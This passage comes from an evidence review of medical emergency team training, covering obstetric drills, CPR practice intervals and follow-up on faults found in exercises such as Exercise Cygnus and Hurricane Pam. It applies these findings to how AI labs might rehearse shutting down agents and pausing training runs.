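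Within that total, the odds of injury from a stuck shoulder were half as high with training, but the odds of invasive treatment for severe bleeding were more than twice as high. The first result supports the Bristol finding only weakly, because the interval for its odds ratio reaches 0.99, where 1 would mean no difference, and because it is one of several outcomes the researchers examined.

The second result may not mean that the course did harm, though it appears to. According to Papageorgiou and colleagues, the Dutch researchers later argued that the course had encouraged staff to treat bleeding more actively, and they left severe bleeding out of the combined outcome in their cost calculations. This explanation is plausible, but it deserves some suspicion because it came after a disappointing result. An AI lab could easily make a similar mistake by counting every pause of a model as a failure.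 A successful exercise that led staff to pause models more often would then appear to have made things worse.

Another trial, *Effect of a cluster randomised team training intervention*, looked at women whom midwives referred to a hospital during childbirth. It also found no effect on adverse outcomes for mothers or babies.

Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical research, has examined these trials twice. Its 2020 review, *Simulation-based obstetric team training to improve the overall outcome*, covers eight randomized trials and found that the training probably improves how teams perform in practice. It found little or no difference in combined measures of harm, and almost no difference in low Apgar scores. Some results are more hopeful, including a possible 30 percent fall in newborn deaths, but the evidence for that is weak and no effect is also possible.

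A broader Cochrane review, *The effects of interactive training of healthcare providers* (2019), is less encouraging. It covers 11 trials, nine of them on mothers and newborns, and excludes anything measured only in a simulation. The reviewers, who include Draycott and others from the PROMPT group, are uncertain whether the training changes what staff do or what happens to patients. The two reviews count different trials and outcomes, which explains some of the difference. Both teams of reviewers are more confident about the limits of the evidence than about any benefit to patients, though they had good reason to hope for better results.

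### Trends and selective evidence

A before-and-after study cannot separate the effect of training from the effects of everything else that changed. In Scotland, low Apgar scores were a fifth more common after PROMPT training than before it, so a simple comparison would have suggested that the training harmed babies. In a hospital that was already improving, the same method would make a useless course look effective.

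The timing of training can also mislead, because hospitals often start it after a bad year. *Impact of Structured Shoulder Dystocia Training on Rates of Neonatal Injuries* (Saylor, Dria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Texas hospital that began its course after newborn intensive care staff noticed a rise in injuries. Injuries from stuck shoulders then fell from 0.45 to 0.18 percent of deliveries. They might well have fallen anyway, since a more ordinary year tends to follow an unusually bad one, and the whole change could have been chance. AI companies will be prone to misjudge their exercises in the same way, because many will hold their first serious exercise just after their first serious incident.

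*Effects of Resuscitation and Simulation Team Training on the Outcome of Neonates*, a study from South Tyrol in Italy, covered 61 newborns with brain injury from lack of oxygen. Outcomes were better after team training began, and the improvement seemed to last through a year in which no training could take place. The staff may have remembered what they had learned, or something else may have improved and still been in place.

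These problems probably inflate Bristol's results but don't fully explain them. A bad year can't account for an improvement that lasted more than a decade. A general trend toward better care also doesn't explain well why staff suddenly became more than twice as likely to relieve pressure on the cord, the kind of action the course teaches.

It's harder to dismiss the possibility that Bristol gets attention because its results happened to be unusually good. If 50 hospitals start a training program and outcomes improve in some and worsen in others by chance, the best of them will look impressive, and its doctors will write papers about it. Of the 42 studies that Papageorgiou and colleagues reviewed, 37 reported improvements, and the reviewers worry that some studies gave few details of their negative findings. That record is suspiciously good, given that the program's largest randomized test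 had a null result.

### Attendance, ownership and equipment

The program's supporters plausibly attribute the Scottish result mainly to how the units carried out the training. Bristol aims to train 95 percent of every staff group, so it requires everyone to attend each year and has a system for releasing staff from clinical work. In Australia, where the benefits were small, only about half the staff had the training. The Scottish researchers couldn't determine what share of staff each unit trained, but doubted that any had reached 90 to 95 percent within a year.

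The Scottish data provide one rough test of this. The longer a unit had been giving the course, the more of its staff should have taken it, so its results should have gradually improved. But units that had been training for two years did no better than units in their first six months. Attendance could still be the explanation, because trained staff may have left or the courses may have lapsed. The 2019 Cochrane review also found no clear link between the proportion of staff trained and the results, but with only 11 very different trials, it could easily have missed one.

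High attendance may also be a sign that a hospital is well organized, since it has to keep the ward running while giving nearly every member of its maternity staff a day away each year. Such a hospital would probably have safer births than its neighbors even without the training.

The location of the training doesn't fully explain the results either. Dutch staff traveled to a simulation center and Scottish staff trained locally, but neither trial found a clear overall benefit. Local ownership of the course, which involves more than holding it on site, is a more promising explanation. In Bristol, the people who ran the course also ran the ward, and they taught from the ward's own complaints and performance data. The Scottish units received a packaged course developed elsewhere and adapted it freely. Some dropped the sessions on monitoring the baby's heartbeat, and several also dropped the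 training on delivering babies whose shoulders get stuck.

A unit can't benefit from a session it never held, but supporters can stretch this argument too far. If they credit the training for every success and blame the people who delivered it for every failure, no result could ever count against the training. And the version that matters to an organization deciding whether to buy a program is the one ordinary managers will actually deliver.

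*How to be a very safe maternity unit* (Liberati, Tarrant and colleagues, 2019) gives the best account of what else was going on in Bristol. Researchers observed the unit for about 143 hours, in 2014–15 and again in 2017. They saw plenty of signs that rehearsal carried over to real emergencies. A doctor who had handled a cardiac arrest during labor said that for the first five minutes, "I was in complete drill mode". But they also describe much that wasn't training, such as doctors and midwives sharing a coffee room and senior staff talking openly about their own mistakes. One registrar, a fairly junior doctor, told a visiting consultant to stop pulling on a baby's head. When he carried on, the registrar gently pushed him aside and delivered the baby.

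Equipment had changed too. A maternity care assistant complained of "running in and out of this room like a tennis ball" during emergencies and asked why nobody put the tools together. The unit made boxes that each held everything needed for one type of emergency. A study by Papageorgiou and colleagues of 19 teams managing a simulated seizure suggests why that could help. People in the faster teams left the room a median of three times, compared with six in the slower teams. A team's speed had no clear connection with its members' knowledge or manual skill. The boxes also help staff who have never taken the course, such as temporary midwives.

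The boxes fit the emergency managers' case for fixing faults, but the Bristol evidence doesn't separate their effect from the training's, because the two were introduced together and the course was one of the places where staff pointed out problems with the ward. Liberati and colleagues conclude that PROMPT was "far from a magic bullet" and that the program and the unit's culture sustained each other. Two of them are senior staff on the unit, which gave them unusual access but may also have made them sympathetic to it.

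When the researchers last visited, in 2017, the training continued as before, but the unit was short of staff and money, and some of the habits that had kept it safe were weakening. A registrar said it felt "increasingly like a battle to keep [the unit] safe". The study has no injury figures for that year, so it can't show whether more babies were harmed, but it suggests that a well-rehearsed team still needs enough people on shift.

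Most likely, the training at Bristol changed what staff did in a few well-defined emergencies, and the unit was capable enough to turn this and its equipment changes into better outcomes. Trends and luck probably made the effect look larger than it was. Hospitals that adopt only the course can expect some change in behavior, but there may be no measurable change in harm.

### Frequent practice in Tanzania

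A recent program in Tanzania reproduced more of what Bristol did than the Scottish program had. It trained local staff in 30 hospitals and health centers to lead simulations on their own wards. They received their own clinical data every week, looked for weaknesses and planned practice sessions to address them. Torgeirsen, Kamala and colleagues (2025) report in *Frequency of team simulation and reduction in maternal deaths* that maternal deaths fell from 240 to 60 per 100,000 births. They also found that facilities tended to have fewer deaths in the month after they held more simulations.

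Simulation can't easily explain all of a fall as large as 75 percent. In a typical month, the median facility held no team simulations, and fewer than half the recorded sessions concerned emergencies in mothers. The weekly data, regular visits from mentors and the attention of an international research project may each have saved lives. Well-run facilities would probably hold more simulations and lose fewer patients even if the simulations had no effect. The baseline period was also during the pandemic, when conditions may have been worse than usual.

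Differences between the regions are slight evidence that simulation mattered. Deaths fell by roughly three-quarters or more in four of the five regions. They barely changed in Tabora, going from 0.14 to 0.13 percent, and staff there didn't begin team simulations until five months after the program started. But Tabora's baseline is based on nine deaths, and whatever delayed the simulations may have held back the rest of the program there too.

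*Practice, Experiences, and Facilitators of Simulation-Based Training* reports 35,101 individual practice sessions on a newborn resuscitation simulator in the program's first year, but only 266 team simulations. The simulator sat in the ward, where staff could use it on their own. An AI company could do something similar with little effort by keeping a test agent running that any on-call engineer can practice shutting down during a quiet hour.

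### Exercises for whole organizations

In most of the training described so far, staff practice a hands-on procedure. An AI tabletop is more like the exercises that hospitals and health agencies hold for epidemics, floods and terrorist attacks, where much of the work is deciding, communicating and moving people around. The evidence on those exercises is much weaker.

In 2017, Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed research on health emergency exercises. The studies they found mostly reported participants' gains in knowledge and confidence, and the gaps that the exercises revealed in plans. These findings are useful for assessing an exercise, but they provide very little evidence about the next emergency, because hardly any of the studies followed up. The review of 36 studies of hospital disaster exercises discussed earlier also doesn't show whether the hospitals' revised plans worked.

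In 2020, Skryabina's group asked health staff who had responded to terrorist attacks in the UK whether earlier exercises had helped. Many thought they had. Their opinion deserves some weight, since they were there and could point to particular things they had rehearsed. But they couldn't know how they would have done without the exercises. People who have coped with something terrible together may also be inclined to think well of their preparation. And those who attend exercises tend to have a role in emergency planning, so they would probably feel readier than their colleagues anyway.

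Attacks are too rare for a proper comparison. Bristol saw 324 births with stuck shoulders in the four years before its training began, while a city hospital may face one mass shooting in a generation. Better research methods can only partly make up for this. The claim that organization-level exercises improve real responses therefore rests mainly on testimony and on the reasonable assumption that a plan with fewer known faults works better. Clarke's oil companies would have praised their spill plan until they had to use it, so such testimony can be unreliable.

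### What the successful programs shared

The programs with the best results share several features. People practiced the task physically, and the task was specific enough for an observer to say whether they had done it right. In the team programs, people trained with the colleagues they would respond with. The training continued for years, because the effect of a single session fades. *Does the effect of one-day simulation team training in obstetric emergencies decline* (2017), a further analysis of the Dutch trial, recommends repeating the training every three months. The Bristol and Tanzania programs also routinely collected data on real emergencies and used it to decide what to practice.

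This list is a sensible starting point for a designer, but it comes from studying successes. Nobody has spent a comparable 143 hours studying a Scottish unit where PROMPT made no difference, and such a unit might have had most of the same features. The 2019 Cochrane review compared trials by location, length, leadership and whether different professions trained together, but couldn't identify an essential feature.

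An AI lab can still use the pattern to predict where rehearsal is likely to help. The strongest findings are for tasks like relieving pressure on an umbilical cord or keeping a catheter sterile, where staff know what to do and the hard part is doing it quickly and correctly. Cutting off an agent's credentials is a similar task. Deciding whether to pause a training run is a judgment call, and medicine has no comparable success in training people for those.

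### A trial that separates training from repair

To settle the main dispute, researchers need to separate the effect of training from the effects of the changes that come with it, which another comparison of training with no training would not do. They could randomly assign hospitals to four groups: training only, emergency boxes and clearer procedures only, both, or usual practice. If the boxes and procedures alone worked as well as the combination, the emergency managers would be largely right, and hospitals could save a great deal of staff time.

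The fourth group used to be the obstacle because the Scottish researchers thought the earlier results were too encouraging to ethically leave some units untrained throughout. Their own findings have weakened that objection. Researchers would also have to record what usual care includes. In a South African trial, *Effects of emergency obstetric care training on maternal and perinatal outcomes*, every facility already held monthly emergency drills before the new workshops began. A trial like that can show whether additional training helps, but not whether training is better than none.

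The choice of outcome matters even more. To reliably detect a one-fifth fall in the rate of low Apgar scores from Scotland's 1.3 percent, researchers would need about 27,000 births in each group, and more to allow for differences between hospitals. The Bristol cord study detected an 11-minute improvement with 62 cases. Response times vary less than harm does and are closer to what the training is meant to change. Researchers should still record harm, but they would be unwise to depend on it.

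Where real emergencies are too rare even for that, the next best test is an unannounced simulation like those the Dutch group ran. In *Effect of obstetric team training on team performance*, researchers went to all 24 hospitals in the trial more than six months after the training and ran two unannounced simulations in each hospital's own delivery rooms. One scenario was a baby's shoulder getting stuck during birth, and the other was an amniotic fluid embolism, a rare and often fatal reaction to fluid from the womb entering the mother's blood. Two independent experts judged the videos. AI companies could plan the unannounced drills suggested earlier in the same way, with one on a familiar failure and one on a failure that few of their engineers have seen.

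## How fast the effect fades and how often to repeat

People lose much of an emergency skill within months if they don't use it, and short, frequent practice slows the loss. Medical trials support both claims fairly well, at least for chest compressions. They don't settle how often an AI team should practice, partly because a team can lose readiness even if no one forgets anything. The best-drilled engineer may move to another department, or the command that stopped an agent in March may no longer work in June.

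### How quickly skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles on people who learned a task and then stopped using it. After more than a year, the average loss was 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations (the paper gives both figures). Someone who was average at the end of training would then do worse than about nine in ten freshly trained people. The paper describes this as performing at "less than 92%" of the earlier level, which sounds much milder and seems to confuse a percentile with a percentage.

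The loss didn't grow steadily with time. It averaged 1.0 standard deviations within the first week but only 0.65 between one and three months, probably because researchers tested different tasks at different intervals. The figure for more than a year rests on three results. Laboratories produced 88 percent of the data, and losses may be smaller for what people learn at work. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 35 manuscripts, found an average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship with time.

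A much larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), gives a better timetable, though only for skills that involve movement. People lost half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. If the same holds for shutting down an agent, an engineer may still be quick after half a year but make more mistakes, such as wiping the logs.

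Responding to an AI incident is mostly mental work, so the skill could fade faster than a physical one. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 for cognitive tasks and 0.75 for physical ones. But they excluded studies in which people mentally rehearsed the task between tests, and they cite earlier work showing that mental practice helps people retain cognitive skills in particular. A tabletop is partly mental practice, so it may keep a decision fresh even though it does little for physical skills. Engineers can also read the shutdown commands from a checklist, whereas a nurse can't learn to do chest compressions to the right depth by reading.

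### Monthly, quarterly or yearly practice

*Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019) reports a trial that randomly assigned nurses to practice chest compressions every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. In each session, the nurses made up to three two-minute attempts on a mannequin, with live feedback. To count as excellent in the test after a year, a nurse had to get at least 90 percent of compressions right in depth, speed and release.

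Sullivan and colleagues tested something closer to an incident drill. They gave some ward nurses 15-minute practice sessions on the ward every two, three or six months, and gave others only the standard course. The nurses had to start chest compressions within 20 seconds, deliver a shock within 180 seconds and put a board under the patient.

| Interval between practices | Excellent compressions after a year | Met all three targets on the ward |
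|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% (15 of 26) | Not tested |
| 2 months | Not tested | 73% (11 of 15) |
| 3 months | 26% (12 of 46) | 56% (9 of 16) |
| 6 months | 21% (10 of 47) | 24% (4 of 17) |
| 12 months | 15% (7 of 48) | Not tested |
| Standard course only | Not tested | 6% (1 of 18) |

Nurses who practiced more often did better in both trials, but they also practiced more in total. Another problem is that only 26 people in the first trial's monthly group finished. Yeung, Djarv and colleagues (2020) note in *Spaced Versus Massed Learning in Resuscitation Training (EIT #1601)* that this group had the highest dropout rate. If it also started with about 48 people, and everyone who left would have failed, its success rate falls to about 31 percent, hardly better than quarterly practice.

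The two trials also disagree about how much better it is to practice every three months than every six. In the first, the difference was small, while in Sullivan's, practicing every three months more than doubled the share of nurses who met the targets. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills according to training frequency*, found no difference between the two intervals and suggest that every six months may be enough. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of retraining in children's resuscitation, found no consensus on the best interval, though monthly sessions as short as two minutes may help.

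Yeung and colleagues rate the certainty of evidence from their 17 studies as very low, and they found no study of how well people performed in real resuscitations. The closest evidence comes from a hospital that introduced weekly practices of three to five minutes, after which newborn deaths within 24 hours fell from 11.1 to 7.2 per 1,000. This before-and-after comparison has the same weaknesses as Bristol's. The American Heart Association's *Part 12* (2025) still recommends booster sessions after a one-off course, which seems sensible given that a session can take only a few minutes.

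### One long session or several short ones

These trials mostly compare more practice with less, but a lab with a fixed amount of staff time has to decide how to divide it. Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020), in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, randomly assigned 475 nursing students to four sessions each, spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart. At the start of the fourth session, the daily group scored 90 out of 100 on compressions and 88 on breaths, while the quarterly group scored 81 and 68.

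But the daily group took that test one day after its last practice, while the quarterly group took it three months after, so the trial can't show which group would remember more a year later. It suggests that people pick up a new task faster when the first few sessions are close together. The quarterly group still improved from 60 to 81 on compressions, so three months between sessions didn't undo the learning.

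A trial by Patocka and colleagues, described by Yeung and colleagues, is closer to the lab's choice. Ambulance staff took a course in children's resuscitation either in four weekly sessions or on two consecutive days. Three months later, the weekly group was better at ventilating a baby with a bag and mask and at putting a needle into bone, but no better at compressions. Knowledge scores fell significantly only in the two-day group, from 31.1 to 29.6 out of 33, but the weekly group ended at 29.7, so the two groups finished with about the same knowledge.

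Lee (2026), in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, concludes from 20 studies that total training time matters less than how instructors structure and reinforce the training. That may be right, but Lee lists Oermann's trial as a comparison of spaced with massed training, when it compared four ways of spacing. Based on the better evidence, splitting up the training time probably improves hands-on skills somewhat and is unlikely to do harm.

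### When the people and the tools change

In a fast-growing lab, forgetting may be a smaller problem than changes in staff, authority and tools. No exercise schedule helps an engineer who joined last week, after the exercise. A reorganization can break the response even if everyone remembers it, because the team will page a manager who no longer has the power to pause anything. A tool change can be worse than forgetting a command if an engineer quickly runs the old one and assumes it worked.

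It's better to tie practice to changes in staff, systems or organization than to just practice more often, though more frequent practice would also catch these problems sooner. A newcomer should do the shutdown drill before their first on-call shift. Whoever replaces the paging or credentials system should rerun the drill that depends on it, preferably the same day. After a reorganization, spending ten minutes checking who can now pause a training run may be more useful than another full exercise.

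Ambulance services have a similar difficulty with staff who rarely see a cardiac arrest. *Education, Implementation, and Teams* (Greif, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) suggests that services track each person's resuscitation experience and, where possible, make sure every team includes someone with recent exposure. The evidence for this is very weak, but a lab could copy the idea with little effort by never putting two people on call together if neither has done the drill.

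### A year's practice for a team of twelve

Suppose twelve engineers share on-call duty in pairs, so that each is on call one week in six. The lab allows 48 staff hours a year for practice, enough for one four-hour exercise for all twelve. Suppose also that six of the twelve are replaced at an even pace during the year, and that everyone who leaves attended the exercise. This turnover is high, but it includes internal transfers.

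With one exercise a year, the number of members who have joined since the last exercise averages three over the year and reaches six by the end. At that point, if the lab pairs people at random, there is a 23 percent chance that neither person on call has ever rehearsed.

| Plan | Staff hours | Longest gap between practices | Members who joined since the last one, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 4-hour exercise | 48 | 12 months | 3 |
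| Four 1-hour exercises | 48 | 3 months | 0.75 |
| Twelve 20-minute drills | 48 | 1 month | 0.25 |
| A 10-minute drill for each pair as it comes on call, plus two 75-minute exercises | 47 | 6 weeks for the drill, 6 months for the exercise | None on call for the drill, 1.5 for the exercise |

The monthly plan looks good in the table, but its 20-minute sessions may leave only ten minutes for the scenario after people arrive and set aside time for a debriefing. That is enough time to revoke an agent's credentials, but not to argue properly about whether to stop a training run. Attendance would probably also fall, as it did among the nurses who practiced monthly.

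The last plan is probably the best use of the hours. Each engineer does the hands-on drill eight or nine times a year, always just before they might need it, without gathering twelve people in a room. The two longer exercises leave time for judgment and a full debriefing. These totals exclude planning time, and counting it would favor the short drill because the lab can use the same test agent every week.

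Medical trials broadly support this plan. They give good reason to think that once a year is too seldom to practice a manual skill, and that a session of a few minutes can be worth holding. They don't show that repeating a session every six weeks is better than every eight, or that skill at deciding to pause a model fades at the same rate as skill at chest compressions. Yeung and colleagues found only limited data on teamwork. In one of the few trials that measured it, by Bender and colleagues, some staff had a booster session nine months after a course in newborn resuscitation. Six months after the booster, they scored 18.8 out of 25 for teamwork, against 16.2 for staff who didn't have one. This slightly supports the six-month exercise.

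### Practicing with language models

Staff time is often the main cost of an exercise, and much of it goes to people who are only there to answer questions. A language model can play the security team or a worried official at any hour, so one engineer could practice alone. Researchers have started to build such exercises for cybersecurity.

Researchers began by having AI models play without people. In AutoBnB, teams of models played Backdoors & Breaches, a card game in which defenders try to uncover four hidden stages of a cyberattack. The teams uncovered all four stages in at most 36 percent of games. Current models would presumably do better, but games without human players don't train people.

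In *AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025), a person plays with model teammates. The player discusses the attack with them in a chat window and chooses what to investigate, and a simulated roll of a 20-sided die decides whether the investigation succeeds. One teammate acts as a mentor who is supposed to wait, then ask questions, then give hints, and reveal the answer only as a last resort. A separate tutor looks up background material on request.

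Four graduate students tried it for about an hour each. When asked about preparing alone for a job interview, they said they were more likely to use it than the physical cards, by 4.25 to 2.25 on a five-point scale. But they hadn't used the cards in the study, and a group card game is awkward for preparing alone. All four got full marks on a three-question quiz, but nobody had tested them beforehand, so the pilot can't show that they learned anything.

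*EduSOC* (Higgins, Thompson et al., 2026) describes a simulated security operations center, the team that watches for attacks on an organization, in which AI models play the students' colleagues. Students investigate simulated alerts and decide which to escalate. They can question five model-run teams, each with limited information. The network team, for example, can discuss unusual traffic but has no information about who owns an account. Ordinary software decides in advance whether each alert represents a real attack and generates the evidence. The models only answer questions about that evidence, and their instructions forbid them to reveal whether the attack is real. An AI lab should copy this arrangement, since a model that invents facts during the exercise may contradict the logs.

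Higgins and colleagues tested 50 students before and after a 90-minute session. Average knowledge rose from 6.5 to 7.4 out of 10, with nearly all the improvement among postgraduates in security. Confidence rose in all three classes, most among the management undergraduates, whose knowledge had barely changed. The students answered the same questions both times, and the study had no comparison group or later test. Some students complained that the model colleagues were vague or inconsistent.

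These systems could plausibly make practice easier to repeat. If an engineer can use a quiet afternoon to practice asking a reluctant head of research for a pause, they may do it ten times a year instead of once. No one has tested whether they would then ask a real head of research any sooner. The lab would have to make the model hard enough to persuade for the practice to be useful, and keep the transcripts secure because they would reveal the team's weak points.

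### Finding the right interval

The interval between hands-on drills is easier to study than debriefing methods, because one engineer can do a shutdown drill alone, so researchers can randomize individuals instead of teams. To reliably detect a difference as large as 58 versus 26 percent, they would need about 36 people per group, which a few labs could manage together. Detecting a difference of 26 versus 21 percent would take more than 1,100 people per group, which may be one reason medicine still hasn't settled whether three-month or six-month intervals are better.

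Each group should practice for the same total time over the year, but in monthly, quarterly or yearly sessions. Each person would face an unannounced drill on a random date, and researchers would score only the first attempt, since people relearn quickly once they start. Researchers should also test everyone who skipped the practices, because those people will still be on call. Separate results for newcomers and for people whose tools had changed would show how much readiness the lab loses through forgetting and how much through changes in its staff and tools. Another group could do the same practice with an AI model as the colleague.

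Labs can't use such a trial to find the right interval for practicing judgment calls until they agree on what a good decision to pause looks like. A lab can set the interval for the shutdown drill without waiting for a trial. It can start by running the drill every six weeks and recording how long each person takes and how long it has been since their last drill. It can then lengthen the gap until people slow down or start making mistakes.

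## Whether organizations fix the faults that exercises find

Repeating an exercise keeps people's skills fresh but doesn't fix the faults it finds. A lab that runs its shutdown drill every six weeks may run into the same missing permission eight times a year if nobody grants it. Two hospital programs that tracked the faults they found had fixed 28 and 45 percent of them a few months later. Official inquiries into two disasters describe government authorities that had rehearsed a similar emergency beforehand but had left much of the repair work undone.

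### How a finding gets lost

Suppose that in a night drill, an engineer can't revoke a research agent's credentials because the only two people with permission, both on the infrastructure team, are asleep. The lab can fail to fix this problem at any of seven steps.

| Step | What should happen | How the finding disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Note | An observer writes down the time and the error message | The observer writes "some access issues" |
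| Debriefing | The group agrees on what the delay cost and what caused it | Time runs out, or someone wipes the board |
| Report | The fault appears near the top, in plain words | It is item 17 of 22 |
| Owner | The head of infrastructure accepts the job | The report assigns it to "engineering" |
| Budget | A manager frees an engineer for two days | The work waits for a quiet week |
| Change | On-call engineers get a limited emergency permission | The team writes a policy about emergency permissions |
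| Retest | A different engineer revokes test credentials at night | The lab closes the item when the policy comes out |

Meshel and colleagues point out that facilitators often write a debriefing's main points on a whiteboard, then erase them for the next group, so some findings are lost within minutes. At their own hospital, debriefing records also list the action taken and its outcome, and staff tell the participants what changed. An AI lab should copy that last step in particular, since people who never hear back have little reason to mention the next fault.

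### What hospitals find and what they fix

Hospitals usually find faults when they run simulations. In 2013, Mary Patterson and colleagues reported 73 latent safety threats from 90 in situ simulations in an emergency department. *Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation* reports 106 from 74 simulations, after the researchers merged duplicates. Some staff didn't know where the defibrillator was. A newborn unit described in *A Neonatal Intensive Care Unit's Experience with Implementing an In-Situ Simulation* found only four in 15 simulations. The unit dealt with one by putting a laminated card of epinephrine doses in the emergency box.

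In New Zealand, the organizers of 67 half-day courses with three simulations each recorded 885 threats, or more than four per simulation. Much of the variation in the number of threats found probably comes from how people count them. The organizers filled in a form with menus of possible threats, which would prompt anyone to find more.

Fewer researchers have checked whether hospitals resolved the threats, and Patterson's group gave no figures on this. *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation*, the New Zealand study, found that hospitals had resolved 28 percent of the 278 threats it followed up after three months.

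| Type of threat | Resolved after three months |
|---|---|
| Equipment | 22 of 46 (48%) |
| Environment, such as room layout | 14 of 33 (42%) |
| Organization | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| Tasks | 14 of 51 (27%) |
| Staff | 11 of 47 (23%) |
| Teamwork | 9 of 77 (12%) |

The true rate may be lower, because the researchers got follow-up reports from only 20 of the 67 courses, and the organizers judged their own success. If the other 47 courses led to no fixes, the rate would be 9 percent. But three months is a short time to rebuild a room or change how two departments work together.

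Hospitals were not clearly more likely to fix the more dangerous threats. They resolved 26 percent of the moderate threats and 32 percent of the extreme ones, leaving 13 of the 19 extreme threats open. The researchers assigned these ratings and didn't show them to the hospitals, so the hospitals couldn't have used them to set priorities. People seem to have fixed what they could fix themselves. A nurse who asked the head of radiology about lead aprons got no reply, "because it's not her department". A doctor complained that nobody was responsible for acting on the list. Larger hospitals fixed less, although that result only just reached statistical significance. At one hospital, where the chief medical officer ran the simulations, problems moved up the hierarchy quickly.

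The engineer's missing permission is a small technical fault, but it is more like the lead aprons than the kind that gets fixed. The permission belongs to another team, which may have good security reasons for restricting it.

A children's resuscitation program in Queensland, Australia, did better. *Outreach simulation for system improvement* (St-Onge-St-Hilaire, Lawton and colleagues, 2025) reports that hospitals had resolved 45.5 percent of 242 issues at follow-up and were working on another 44.6 percent. Before each course ended, participants agreed on solutions and named a local person to pursue each one. The program then sent the hospital a two-page summary that began with its strengths, and later went through the issues by phone or email. This follow-up averaged 47 minutes per course.

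That is very cheap, but the comparison with New Zealand favors the program. Its follow-up typically came after 161 days, rather than three months as in New Zealand, which left more time for fixes. Two-thirds of its issues concerned drug safety or equipment, which tend to be easier to fix than teamwork. An issue can also be labeled "work in progress" when nobody has worked on it since the first meeting. The program aimed to send each summary within 14 days but typically took 40.

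The evidence is thinner for disaster exercises. *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events* (Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach, 2022) reviewed 22 papers and found that 13 of them, or 59 percent, reported actions that the organizers had taken or would take. That figure includes promises as well as completed repairs, and some of the 13 papers didn't specify the actions. Hospitals may also have fixed things without writing about it. Only two of the papers concerned tabletops. Ledbury and colleagues suggest that a big exercise takes so much preparation that the organizers come to treat it as the end of the job.

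### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people from the UK's governments, health services, local agencies and prisons spent three days rehearsing an influenza pandemic. The scenario began in the pandemic's seventh week, with up to half the population affected and at least 200,000 extra deaths. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the exercise produced 22 detailed lessons and the conclusion that the country's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The health service, social care and the services that handle the dead all lacked the capacity to expand. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would have needed a lot of support to take them.

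Four months later, a committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza, but the inquiry found no mention of that conclusion in the meeting record. The ministers agreed that officials should consider keeping nonessential workers at home, plan for different kinds of pandemic, and look at more radical ways to control transmission. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board took charge of the follow-up, but its work plan left out all three.

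The board soon fell behind. In August 2017, the official who ran the civil contingencies staff warned of "a lack of resource committed to the programme". Ministers moved the deadline from early 2018 to early 2019. Then staff left to work on Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, and the board went a year without meeting. The ministers' committee it reported to did not meet after February 2017.

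The inquiry concludes that the board would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer. It also blames secrecy, turnover among ministers and officials, and a bureaucracy that produced documents instead of capacity. Many of the people who would have had to fix the faults had never seen the list of them. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that coordinate emergency services in an area, took part in Cygnus, and the association that represents local councils didn't get the report until 2020, after another organization had gone to court.

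Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that hearing about the board had reassured him because it meant there was "a resourced structure to make it happen".

In June 2020, officials classed eight of the 22 lessons as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as still in progress (UK Government, 2023). These labels are unreliable. Officials marked the work on expanding hospital care "complete" because they had two internal briefing papers, although the health service was still developing the guidance that hospitals would use. They marked the strategy for antiviral drugs "ongoing" partly because they keep it under permanent review. A lab's tracking system could easily go wrong in both ways.

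The inquiry believes the UK would have been far better prepared if it had acted on its past exercises. That is plausible for social care, where much of the planning was unfinished. But Exercise Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic that had already spread, so nobody rehearsed stopping the spread. Acting on all 22 of its lessons would not have given the country a mass testing system.

### Hurricane Pam

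Emergency planners in Louisiana began a plan for a catastrophic hurricane after one narrowly missed New Orleans in 1998. The *Hurricane Pam* chapter of the US Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina describes nearly five years of delays before FEMA paid for the plan. By then the planners had only six weeks. They held an exercise to write the plan, reversing the usual order. When FEMA found their proposal too expensive, the planners dropped six topics, including evacuation before the storm, which officials thought other plans already covered.

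In July 2004, more than 300 people spent a week on a scenario in which a slow hurricane called Pam floods New Orleans and kills 67,000 people. Hundreds of thousands need evacuation afterwards, and hospital generators fail. The contractor had a 120-page draft plan ready by early August. A follow-up session in September did not take place because FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for travel, about 1 percent of what it eventually committed to the project. The Senate report also faults Louisiana, which could have considered paying for the travel itself.

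At the next workshop, in late July 2005, participants worked out that the authorities should have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before a hurricane struck. They noted that planning for the buses and passengers was less than 10 percent done. The city had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. No level of government had arranged the 600 buses when Katrina arrived a month later, on August 29. Rescue crews pulled thousands of people out of the water and took many to dry ground, where some waited days without food, water or transport.

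The Senate report concludes that Pam still improved the response to Katrina. Responders used medical triage centers that planners had refined at a workshop the week before the storm. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports that state and local officials also told a hearing that the exercise had helped, though they were defending their own work. The contractor's chief executive, Beriwal (2005), described the plan as version 1.0 when Katrina required version 10.0.

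Britain had three years and a board whose job was to fix the faults, and it let the work lapse. But people in Louisiana knew what they needed and were still working on it when the hurricane came, so a faster start might have been enough there.

### The draft law that was ready

One of the fixes made after Cygnus was used in a real emergency. Participants had recommended considering changes in the law to help hospitals expand and keep essential services running. Officials then drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill, which, according to the government's list, became the initial basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020.

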